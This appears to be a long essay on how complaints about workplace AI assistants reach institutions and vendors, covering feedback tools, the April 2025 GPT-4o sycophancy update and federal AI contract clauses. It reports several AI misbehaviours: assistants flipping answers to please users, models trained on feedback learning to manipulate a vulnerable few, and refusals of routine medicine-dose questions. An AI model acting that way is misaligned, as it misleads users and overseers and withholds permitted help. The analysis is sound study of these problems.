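People who share an assistant may also produce similar work without making mistakes, such as two accurate briefings with the same structure and many of the same phrases. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) studied this kind of sameness in book reviews and code. The models' reviews were overwhelmingly positive and covered a much smaller range than human ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but reduced the variety of the stories as a group.

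Whether this is a problem depends on the work. A tax office may want all its letters to sound alike, but a design team that asks ten people for ideas wants different ideas.

Sameness can also stop a group from discovering something better. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. They modeled people who repeatedly choose between two options, can see the results of earlier choices, and always pick whichever has done better so far. If the better option happens to do badly at first, a group that shares all its information may abandon it for good. If the same people are split into separate groups, each group has its own chance of finding the better option. The problem is less serious in practice because real people have varied tastes and don't always follow recommendations.

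Similar work can also contain the same errors. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* warns that if programmers at several companies get nearly the same code from their assistants, their products may have the same security weaknesses. But the amount of variation in wording does not by itself show whether an assistant is wrong or has improved.

### Agreement and missing complaints

Somebody has to notice a wrong answer before anyone can complain about it. Users often can't check an answer themselves, so a colleague's different answer may be the only clue that something is wrong. When colleagues tend to get the same wrong answers, users lose many of these clues.

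Suppose two colleagues ask the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 50 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the second colleague will have the right answer to 47 or 48 of the questions that the first got wrong, so they could find those mistakes by comparing answers. At a correlation of 0.3, the second colleague will have the right answer to only 33 of them. At a correlation of 1, they will agree on all 50 mistakes and find none. An institution that judged its assistant by the number of complaints might therefore rate it highest when users' errors were most correlated, even though the error rate was the same.

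Two different wrong answers can still alert people to a problem, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts how often two models give the same wrong answer. At a correlation of 0.3, the two colleagues are both wrong on about 17 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, as pairs of models did on HELM when both were wrong, about ten of the errors will go unnoticed. The other seven will produce a visible disagreement.

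People react to the errors they see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) showed participants an AI tool that made one, three or five errors, then asked them to bid to use it. The average bid was $0.27 after one error and $0.21 after five. A user who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to lower their opinion of the assistant or report the problem.

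Agreement can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes *correlation neglect*, in which a person gives an AI's advice the same weight however much its evidence overlaps with their own. An official could similarly treat a colleague's agreement as independent support when both had asked the same assistant. General caution about AI advice may offset some of this, since the workers studied in the paper gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that would have been rational.

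An institution can find some shared errors without waiting for a complaint or knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed were true were false, and the check alone could show that at least 11% were. It misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Still, a ministry could run the same check on its own assistant with questions from its staff's daily work.

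Under a mandate, the employees most likely to notice a shared error may be those who secretly use a different assistant and can compare its answers with the approved one's. They also have the most reason to keep quiet about what they find.

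## What happens to one user's complaint

Suppose a university finance officer asks the assistant that staff are required to use whether a colleague can claim for a hotel, and it answers yes. The officer doubts this and objects, and the assistant apologizes and changes its answer to no. The officer then pretends to disagree with the new answer, and the assistant changes it back to yes.

The complaint may involve two separate faults. The assistant may have found an old version of the travel policy, which the university's administrators could replace the same afternoon. It also changes its answer to agree with whoever is asking. That tendency comes mostly from post-training, so a lasting fix has to come from the model's developer. The officer can click the thumbs-down button or write to the help desk, but neither goes directly to the people who train the model.

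### What the button sends

A rating is quick to give but can leave out most of the problem. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features that drew on a survey of early users, concluded that the features encourage simple, frequent feedback on performance and discourage discussion among users. The officer can mark an answer as bad, but the rating button doesn't show whether colleagues have had the same problem.

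When the officer clicks thumbs-down in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft receives the rating immediately. It receives the prompt and the answer only if the officer presses Submit in the pane that opens. The officer may also be able to include the chat history, the files Copilot used and technical logs. This optional material is the useful part of this complaint, because the hotel answer alone looks like a simple mistake. The chat history would show the assistant reversing itself twice, and the files might include the old policy.

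Some users can send much less feedback than others. Google lets people who use Gemini inside Docs or Gmail choose a type of problem, write a comment and share the prompt. In the separate Gemini app, people with work accounts can give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By default, US government employees using Copilot can give a rating or pick from a list of likely issues, but can't write a comment. Microsoft collects no prompts, answers or files from them under any setting, and it can't follow up with them through the feedback system. Federal policy encourages agencies to collect feedback from users, but written comments stay off unless an agency turns them on. Without them, Microsoft may learn that an employee got an inaccurate answer but not what the question was.

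A help desk request can explain the problem properly, but it goes to IT staff who may not have seen the conversation. The officer has to copy the exchange into the request, along with the correct rule if the officer knows it.

### What administrators see

The officer's own IT department may read the complaint before anyone at the supplier does. Microsoft warns people who use Copilot at work or school that an administrator can view their feedback, including their name and most of the attached content, and can delete it. According to a 2024 Microsoft guide, only compliance administrators can see who sent each item, while other administrators see feedback without names.

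Administrators who don't read individual comments may rely on a summary. Microsoft gives them a satisfaction rate based on the past 28 days of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and lets them filter it by job function. If 800 of 1,000 ratings are positive, the officer's thumbs-down lowers the rate from 80% to 79.9%. The rate doesn't show whether the other 200 negative ratings were about the assistant's tone or about getting the wrong rule.

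OpenAI's standard surveys are even less likely to reveal the hotel problem. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console* describes surveys that appear in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu 120 and 240 days after an institution sets up its workspace. The questions include how many hours a week ChatGPT saves and whether it has improved the quality of people's work, but none is about wrong answers, refusals or flattery. Administrators can run a survey at other times but can't add their own questions. The officer could truthfully report saving two hours a week without having a chance to mention the travel policy.

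How much administrators can see also depends on the institution. According to the University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu* page, the university collects each user's name, message count and rank by number of messages, but its IT staff can't view individual conversations. They could learn that the officer was the fifth-heaviest user without knowing that any answer had been wrong. OpenAI's *Service terms* allow more access, stating that administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts may be able to open, share and remove users' content.

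An administrator who receives a clear complaint has many ways to act on it. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes controls over which models people can use, which model a new chat starts with, whether ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and which outside apps it can reach. At the university, an administrator could replace the old travel policy and instruct the assistant to quote the relevant clause in every answer about expenses. The assistant could still give in to objections, but the quoted clause would make it easier for the officer to see when it was wrong to do so.

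### Finding out who can fix the problem

Complaints that sound alike can have different causes, and a complaint that goes to the wrong people will probably go no further.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives last year's hotel limit | An old document in the institution's files | The institution's administrators |
| It can't open the expenses database | A missing permission or a faulty connection | Administrators or the supplier |
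| Its source links open the wrong page | The product's software | The supplier |
| It refuses a routine question about medicine doses | The institution's filter or post-training | Administrators or the developer |
| It agrees with whoever spoke last | Post-training | The developer |

Administrators can often find the cause of a complaint by repeating the request and changing one thing at a time. If the assistant refused a question about medicine doses but answers it once they switch off a filter, the filter caused the refusal. If it still refuses with none of the institution's settings in place, the model is the likely cause. The test may take only a few minutes, but administrators need the original prompt and have to run it several times, because the same model can answer differently each time. Without the test, the help desk may respond to a fault in the model by telling the user to write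 better prompts.

Administrators can also combine reports before passing them on. Microsoft lets them submit their own Copilot feedback to supplement what users send. Twenty examples of the assistant abandoning a correct answer would be much more useful to the supplier than one officer's thumbs-down, and the supplier would take them more seriously because they came from a customer that pays for thousands of seats.

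### What the supplier can do with feedback

None of the four suppliers compared here trains its models on institutional customers' conversations by default. Their terms differ on whether they can train on a conversation that a user sends as feedback.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an explicit exception for feedback. If an employee rates an answer in a business version of Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may use it to train its models. It first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs. It leaves out raw material from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that material into the chat. An institution can prevent this by turning off the "Rate chats" setting, described in Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*.

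Google uses feedback to track overall satisfaction, fix bugs and improve its safety features, and may keep it for up to 18 months. It does not use feedback to train the models behind Workspace's AI features. Microsoft also ruled out using Copilot feedback to train *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models that the product runs on. Microsoft says administrators can turn off Copilot feedback for the whole institution or for particular groups of employees.

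OpenAI's terms are harder to interpret. By default, it does not train on data from Enterprise or Edu. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI can't use a customer's prompts and answers to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees, but it can use "feedback" without restriction. OpenAI's Business Terms contain the same feedback clause, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. A thumbs-down probably counts as feedback, but the conversation around it consists of prompts and answers, and the agreement has no provision on which rule applies when a user sends the two together. A university concerned about this should ask OpenAI for a written answer.

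| Product | Does the supplier train on conversations by default? | Can it train on conversations sent as feedback? | Can administrators turn feedback off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | Unclear | Not among the settings OpenAI describes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | Not for foundation models | Yes, including by group |
| Gemini for Workspace | No | Not for the models behind Workspace's AI | Not among the controls Google describes |
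| Claude for business | No | Yes | Yes |

A complaint can improve an assistant without becoming training data. Microsoft's engineers could change how Copilot searches an institution's files so that it prefers the latest version of a policy. Microsoft also works from incidents that customers report and from artificial prompts. An engineer who read the officer's complaint could invent 50 conversations in which a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, then test whether the model gives in. The developer could use that test without seeing the university's data, but somebody has to read the complaint, recognize the general problem and decide that it is worth the work.

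The officer has no contractual right to any of this. OpenAI does not promise in its agreement to correct defects, and only the customer that signed the agreement has rights under it, so the university would have to press the complaint.

### How privacy protection removes users from the data

Private subscribers have weaker data protection by default, but more of their activity can be used to train the model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. The same finance officer could therefore contribute to a future model by complaining about a recipe at home, while their conversations about expenses at work would stay out of training unless the university agreed to share them.

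Institutions have good reason to restrict feedback that shares a chat with the vendor. A user's chat may contain a colleague's name, travel dates and bank details, which the colleague never agreed to share. The University of British Columbia has advised instructors to tell students not to use the feedback buttons in the free version of ChatGPT, because clicking one could unintentionally share the session with OpenAI. This is sensible privacy advice, but students who follow it give up the easiest way to report a bad answer.

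The loss is greatest when people use the assistant differently at work and at home. Suppose private subscribers ask an assistant to apply a written rule in 900,000 conversations, and it fails in 1% of them because most of the rules are simple. Institutional users ask it to apply longer and more complicated rules in another 100,000 conversations, and it fails in 20%. That makes 9,000 failures among private subscribers and 20,000 among institutional users. A developer that sees only the private conversations misses 69% of the failures and estimates the failure rate at 1% instead of 2.9%.

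Developers have other ways to find these failures. They pay specialists to write and grade difficult questions, and many people with demanding jobs also have private accounts. But specialists can't easily anticipate how an assistant will behave under each institution's own settings.

An institution can share some conversations and withhold the rest. OpenAI leaves feedback sharing off by default for organizations that use its models through the developer platform, but an account owner can turn it on for selected projects. University staff could do something similar by hand, rewriting a few dozen failed conversations with invented names and figures, checking that the assistant still fails on them, and sending them to the supplier. This takes work, but it protects the colleague's bank details and gives the developer cases it can test.

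### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from large numbers of users can change a model's behavior, sometimes for the worse. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after the release finished. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

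Part of OpenAI's explanation was that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This stage of post-training pushes the model toward answers that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI thought its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

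A small example shows how an extra signal can reverse a model's preference. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total score, the two answers score

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favors the flattering answer once w is more than one third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore switches the favored answer from the honest one to the flattering one, although users' opinions haven't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

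The episode is good evidence that ratings can influence a model, but it doesn't isolate their effect. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and initially thought the combination might have caused the problem.

OpenAI's tests before the release also show why a few detailed complaints can be more useful than many clicks. The model did well in standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a small-scale comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, so it had no score to support the testers' impression, and it released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behavior problems as a possible reason to stop a launch.

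Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. Behavior that affects so few users would barely change an average satisfaction score.

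Later work suggests that real people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers higher in quality.

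OpenAI then trained directly against sycophancy by scoring answers for it and using the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early measurements on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with a recent version of GPT-4o. This reduces the danger of training on ratings but doesn't remove it, because a developer can only test for faults it already knows about. OpenAI still allows for training on conversations that individual users rate, though it gives no figure for how much ratings count.

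Giving institutional users' ratings more weight might therefore not give them a better assistant. Colleagues who enjoy being agreed with might outvote the finance officer who dislikes it. The officer's written explanation, with the travel policy attached, would help a developer more than the officer's rating.

### Why users stay silent

Many people never complain at all. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), 85% of the 40 employees interviewed recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, for example as a troublemaker. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small. Telling the help desk about a chatbot is also usually safer than criticizing a manager, though the risk grows when the manager chose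 the chatbot or counts how often people use it.

Users' fears about complaining can be realistic. Burris (2012) found in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* that managers tended to rate employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it. An official who reports that the assistant is unreliable may look like someone resisting AI, particularly if the institution has announced that the tool is a success.

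The complaint may also reveal something about the person making it. Copilot's feedback can include the officer's name and the full prompt, so an administrator might learn that the officer hadn't known a basic expenses rule. A student who reports a bad essay outline may reveal to a teacher that they used the assistant for that assignment. Employees who know that Microsoft logs their Copilot chats may not complain, because that could draw attention to a chat nobody would otherwise have read.

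Most of the silence can be explained without fear, though, since people often don't complain even about things they bought for themselves. In *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, Best and Andreasen (1977) found that American households complained about fewer than half of the problems they noticed, and very rarely took one to anyone other than the seller. The finance officer has even less reason to persist, because looking up the hotel rule may be quicker than reporting the mistake.

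Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose an assistant gives a university's staff 400 wrong answers in a month. Staff notice half of them, report 5% of those they notice, and administrators pass one report in ten to the supplier:

400 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.

At these made-up rates, the supplier hears about one wrong answer out of 400. If the university persuaded staff to report twice as many errors, the supplier would hear about two. If administrators instead forwarded every report that pointed to a fault in the product or model, and half of the reports did, the supplier would hear about five, with no extra complaints from staff.

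A reply might also encourage people to report more, since some stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. Microsoft's feedback portal lets users follow the company's response, but administrators can block the portal, and it isn't available to US government customers. Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback, which protects the person who complained but makes it hard for the staff who study the feedback to reply.

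An institution can offer both anonymity and a reply by running its own complaints form. The form could give each complaint a number without asking for a name, and administrators could post what they did about each one on an internal page. The finance officer might learn that the travel policy was fixed on Tuesday and that the supplier had received 14 examples of the assistant changing correct answers. Colleagues who had seen the same behavior could add their own examples.

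## Contract terms that govern how the assistant behaves

OpenAI's agreement contains no promise to correct defects, so a university that passes on the finance officer's complaint can only ask for help. If it wants a right to a fix, it has to negotiate that right before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier.

A preference such as "the assistant should stand by correct answers" is too vague to enforce. The university could make it measurable by requiring the assistant to keep a correct answer at least 95% of the time when a user objects without new evidence. The contract would also have to settle who tests this, how quickly the supplier must fix a failure, and what the university can do if the supplier doesn't.

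The size of the test also matters. An assistant that keeps its answer 96% of the time meets the standard, but it would fail a test of 100 conversations by chance about 21% of the time, compared with about 5% for a test of 1,000. A supplier has good reason to refuse a contract that lets the buyer terminate over a failure in the smaller test.

### Which terms reach the model

Buyers can use several kinds of term to influence behavior, but only some of them can lead to a change in the model.

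| Term | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Quote the relevant rule in every answer about expenses | Usually the settings, sometimes the model |
| Disclosure | Hand over test results and the assistant's standing instructions | Nothing directly |
| Testing | Let the buyer run its own questions | Nothing directly, but it measures the model and settings together |
| Notice of changes | Give the buyer 30 days to compare a new model with the old one | How well the buyer can prepare |
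| Duty to correct | Fix a repeated fault within 30 days | The settings, or the model if the supplier controls it |
| Suspension | Let the buyer stop using the assistant at once | Whether anyone uses it |
| Termination | Let the buyer end the contract and recover some costs | The supplier's income |

A supplier can often meet a specification by editing the assistant's instructions or adjusting a filter. The finance officer's problem is harder to fix because the assistant's tendency to give in comes mostly from post-training. A supplier that trained the model could retrain it, but the new version would normally go to all its customers, so the supplier will probably do this only if it wants the change for everyone.

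Many suppliers have much less control. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, 2026) explained that most companies selling to the US government use another company's model or build products around it. These companies can document their own instructions and check samples of the answers, but they can't see the training data or the model's internal workings. If such a supplier must correct a fault in the model, it can try to work around it with better instructions, ask the developer for help, or switch models.

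### The memo on unbiased AI

US federal agencies already have to include some terms in their AI contracts about how the AI behaves. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under *truth-seeking*, a language model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

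Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to carry out the order. The memo, M-26-04, applies to the language models that agencies buy. For national security systems, it encourages agencies to follow the same rules but does not require it. Agencies must include the principles in new contracts. Where practicable, they should also add the principles to existing contracts before extending those contracts.

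Before buying a model, an agency must request at least four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes its training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback on answers that violate the principles

A vendor can supply all of this without changing how the assistant behaves. A "general inbox" satisfies the feedback requirement, and the memo sets no deadline for reading messages and does not require anyone to answer them.

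When agencies think a particular use requires it, they may request further information about the model's training, standing instructions, filters and bias test results. They can also ask which controls they can adjust and what a reseller has added to the developer's model. The answers could help an administrator work out who is responsible for a fault. But the memo warns that a reseller may know little unless the developer cooperates, and it tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where practicable.

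Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to set up their own process for employees to report violations. A federal employee should therefore be able to complain to both the agency and the vendor, but the memo requires both channels to accept only complaints about the two principles. The finance officer's complaint might qualify in a federal agency, since an assistant that answers yes, then no, then yes to the same factual question is not reliably truthful. A complaint that the assistant refuses routine questions about medicine doses, or takes 800 words to answer a simple question, probably wouldn't qualify.

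Outsiders can't easily judge whether these channels have made a difference, because the memo doesn't require agencies to publish how many reports they receive or what vendors do about them. An agency might receive no reports because its assistant is excellent or because its employees don't know the inbox exists.

To help enforce the principles, the memo tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as *material*, meaning important enough to affect whether the vendor qualifies for the contract and gets paid. This is meant to help an agency terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single false answer would therefore not be grounds for termination if the vendor agreed to fix the problem.

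M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. OpenAI's federal discount runs for another year after that. If the memo expires without a replacement, terms already in agency contracts would presumably still apply, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new contracts.

### The first draft of GSA's clause

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, went much further than the memo when it drafted a standard clause for AI contracts. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the agency published the first draft on March 6, 2026.

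That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included all seven kinds of term in the table. GSA's clause would prevail wherever it conflicted with the supplier's terms of service. One provision gave the government a license to use the assistant for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the assistant from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it did not require suppliers to retrain the model or alter its weights.

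Suppose an official asked for an analysis and the assistant refused. If the supplier's filter had blocked the request, the supplier would have had to change the filter, but if the refusal came from post-training, the supplier could have left the model as it was. The official would have seen the same refusal in both cases.

GSA also wanted suppliers to provide formal channels for feedback, requests for changes and reports of operational concerns. An agency could have used these to report a problem, such as flattery or bad advice, without first classifying it as a security incident. The draft didn't require suppliers to make the changes that agencies requested.

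Under another provision, the government would own all of this feedback, and suppliers could not use feedback containing government data and confidential information to improve their systems, except to carry out the contract. The draft counted every prompt and answer as government data. A supplier could have used a confidential conversation to repair the agency's own settings, but not to train the model that its other customers use. This protects confidential work but makes it harder for one agency's complaint to improve the general model.

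When this rule appeared again in the second draft, the suppliers' coalition asked GSA to remove it, or at least to let suppliers learn from feedback after combining it and removing identifying details. The coalition argued that a supplier might otherwise discover a defect through government use and be unable to fix it for anyone else. This overstated the problem somewhat, because suppliers could still have used feedback that contained no confidential information, but many of the most informative complaints from a government office would be confidential.

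### From the drafts to the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and accepted comments until August 3. It received more than 75, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. It objected to being responsible for other companies' models that it could not control.

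At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described how the terms had changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | Answers must be truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to produce factual answers |
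| Ideological neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality | The model must be neutral | Requirement removed, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Notice that the assistant has got materially worse | Seven days after the supplier identifies it | Seven days | Seven days |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
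| Supplier's share of the cost of removing the assistant after termination for cause | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage chosen for each contract | Capped at 25% of the value of the affected order |

Several changes closely match what suppliers requested. The coalition had argued that no language model can always be truthful, and asked for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of an absolute duty. The final wording is close to both that request and the March draft, so on this point suppliers mainly got GSA to undo a change it had made in June.

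The coalition also asked for a standard cap on the cost of removing an assistant, since suppliers could not price the risk while the percentage was blank, and GSA set one. The June draft required suppliers to report any known failure to follow the clause within 72 hours. The coalition wanted GSA to drop this duty or limit it to risks to government data. Under the final version, suppliers must report only material violations, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

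Suppliers did not get everything they wanted. The coalition had proposed limiting the seven-day rule to changes that suppliers knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer, but the deadline remains. GSA also strengthened the government's right to suspend an assistant and widened the clause's coverage of office software. The June draft exempted a model embedded in a common product, such as a word processor, and the coalition asked for a broader exemption. The final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is an important feature. This coverage is valuable for employees whose assistant comes with their office software, because the older rules against lock-in may not apply to such assistants.

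Suppliers objected to the neutrality requirement, and so did the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other civil-society groups in a joint letter. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). GSA acknowledged using public comments, but the similarity between a request and the final text doesn't show which comment persuaded it.

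The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows but does not require contracting officers to add it to older contracts. Two agencies using the same assistant could therefore have different rights for some time.

### What the final terms let an agency do

Under the accuracy requirement, the supplier must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model, which covers both post-training and settings. A wrong answer is therefore not a breach by itself. An agency would have to show that the supplier's efforts were inadequate, and the developer has most of the evidence about training. A high error rate in the agency's own tests would strengthen its case but might not settle it.

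The seven-day notice has a similar weakness because the seven days begin only when the supplier identifies a problem, which may never happen. Suppose a supplier changes the model on March 1, discovers on March 20 that it has become much less truthful, and reports this on March 27. The supplier has met the deadline, but employees have been getting worse answers for almost four weeks.

The right to test could help an agency find the problem first. The government may run automated tests on the assistant as it is set up for employees, which means testing the model, filters and instructions together. Testing the same model on the developer's website could miss a fault caused by an agency's old travel policy. The March draft would also have let agencies keep their test questions secret, making it harder for a supplier to train the model to pass the test without improving it more generally.

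Suppliers must also use reasonable efforts to let an agency try a replacement model alongside the old one. Zava (2026) says in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the trial should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava advises buyers to write their own test questions beforehand so that they don't spend much of the trial writing them.

A small test could easily mislead the agency. Suppose it tests each model on 100 questions, and the old model fails five while the new one fails ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance more than one time in five. If the agency instead used 400 questions, and the old model failed 20 while the new one failed 40, such models would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 100.

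A supplier that does not control the model has looser obligations. It must tell the agency within five business days of hearing that the developer plans to withdraw a model, and use its best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it can. In a recent example given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in its place. A supplier that passed this on by October 7 would have left an agency almost eight weeks, enough time to compare the models properly. But one FDA employee had considered Claude Sonnet 4.5 irreplaceable for scientific work, and even if a test showed that the replacement was worse for that work, the result would not keep the old model available.

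If testing reveals a serious fault, the agency can suspend the assistant immediately. Suspension protects employees from bad advice, but leaves them without the tool until the agency restores it or finds another. The threat of suspension is most convincing when the agency has a second assistant ready.

Termination can also leave the agency with a large bill because the cap on the supplier's liability depends on the value of the order. On an order of $18,960, the size of the State Department bureau's, the most a supplier would owe under the final clause is $4,740. If removing the assistant and rebuilding the bureau's work elsewhere cost $50,000, the government would pay the other $45,260. On an order for only Google's $0.47 offer, the supplier would owe at most about 12 cents. Introductory prices therefore weaken this protection while agencies are starting to depend on the assistant.

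Both drafts included terms meant to reduce that dependence through *portability*, the ability to move stored work to another product. The March version would have required suppliers to let agencies export conversations, documents and custom knowledge bases in open formats from which another system could reconstruct them. It would also have banned technologies that "create vendor dependencies". The June draft also required usable exports and tools for moving customized work, and barred extra costs that would materially hinder a move.

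The suppliers' coalition accepted portability as a reasonable aim, but wanted its members to be allowed to use their ordinary export tools and charge for additional work. It also feared that suppliers would have to reveal how their products organize data. Zava's and Will's accounts of the final clause don't cover how GSA resolved this dispute.

### The Pentagon's negotiation with Anthropic

Even a very large customer may not get the terms it wants. In early 2026, the Pentagon reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to make Claude available for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

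The Pentagon's contract was worth up to about 20 times as much per year as the university's in the earlier example, yet Anthropic gave up that income. It kept Claude's restrictions even after the government's order and the supply chain risk label. After failing to change Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon moved to another supplier, OpenAI.

Anthropic had more to consider than the contract's value, because accepting the demand could have angered other customers and its own staff. Refusing it brought some public support and a jump in downloads of Claude. A supplier with many other customers can afford to refuse one buyer, especially if those customers approve.

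The case is only weak evidence about more ordinary requests, such as a university asking for better citations, which would not require Anthropic to give up a limit on military use. Anthropic treated the two bans as matters of principle, and it might have been much more willing to promise a month's notice before replacing a model.

The disagreement was also more about permission than the quality of Claude's answers. A contract can allow a customer to use a model for any lawful purpose, but the model may still refuse some of those uses because of its post-training. To remove the refusals, the customer would need the developer to change the model or supply a different version. M-26-04 requires agencies to request the vendor's acceptable use policy, but doesn't give them the right to rewrite it.

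GSA published its March draft a week after the government's break with Anthropic. Its license for any lawful government purpose and its ban on refusals based on suppliers' policies would have given civilian agencies something close to what the Pentagon had demanded. The June draft narrowed the license, a change the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed. A standard clause gives GSA more bargaining power than a single agency has, because a company that rejects it could lose many government customers. But it also gives suppliers a reason to resist together.

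### Whose wishes the contract carries

Most federal employees who lost access to Claude had no part in the military dispute. Their interests as users could differ from the government's as a buyer, and a contract gives legal force only to what the buyer demands.

GSA's consultation concentrated on the companies that would have to follow the clause. GSA asked the public, among other things, whether the scope was still too broad, whether the contract clearly defined responsibility for data, and whether it divided duties properly among suppliers. Will's reports quote companies, trade associations, civil-society groups and Tillipman, but no employees who use the assistants or unions representing them. Some of the more than 75 comments may have come from users or unions. But the changes discussed above mostly concern suppliers' duties and liabilities, and none gives an employee the right to a reply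 or a correction.

Stronger terms could make the assistant worse for some users. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought could mean very different things to different people. If an agency decided that any mention of racial disparities in a health report was ideological, it could press the supplier to change the assistant's instructions until the assistant left those disparities out. An employee analyzing maternal deaths might need that information, but the supplier would have little reason to side with the employee. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left some room for political pressure, but less than the earlier drafts.

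Employers and employees can also disagree about records. The final clause requires suppliers to provide summaries of certain steps the assistant takes, such as which sources it retrieved, if the system records them. These summaries could help an employee trace a bad answer to an outdated policy, but they could also show a manager what the employee had been trying to find out. The contract can require the supplier to produce them without settling who may read them or whether they can be used against someone.

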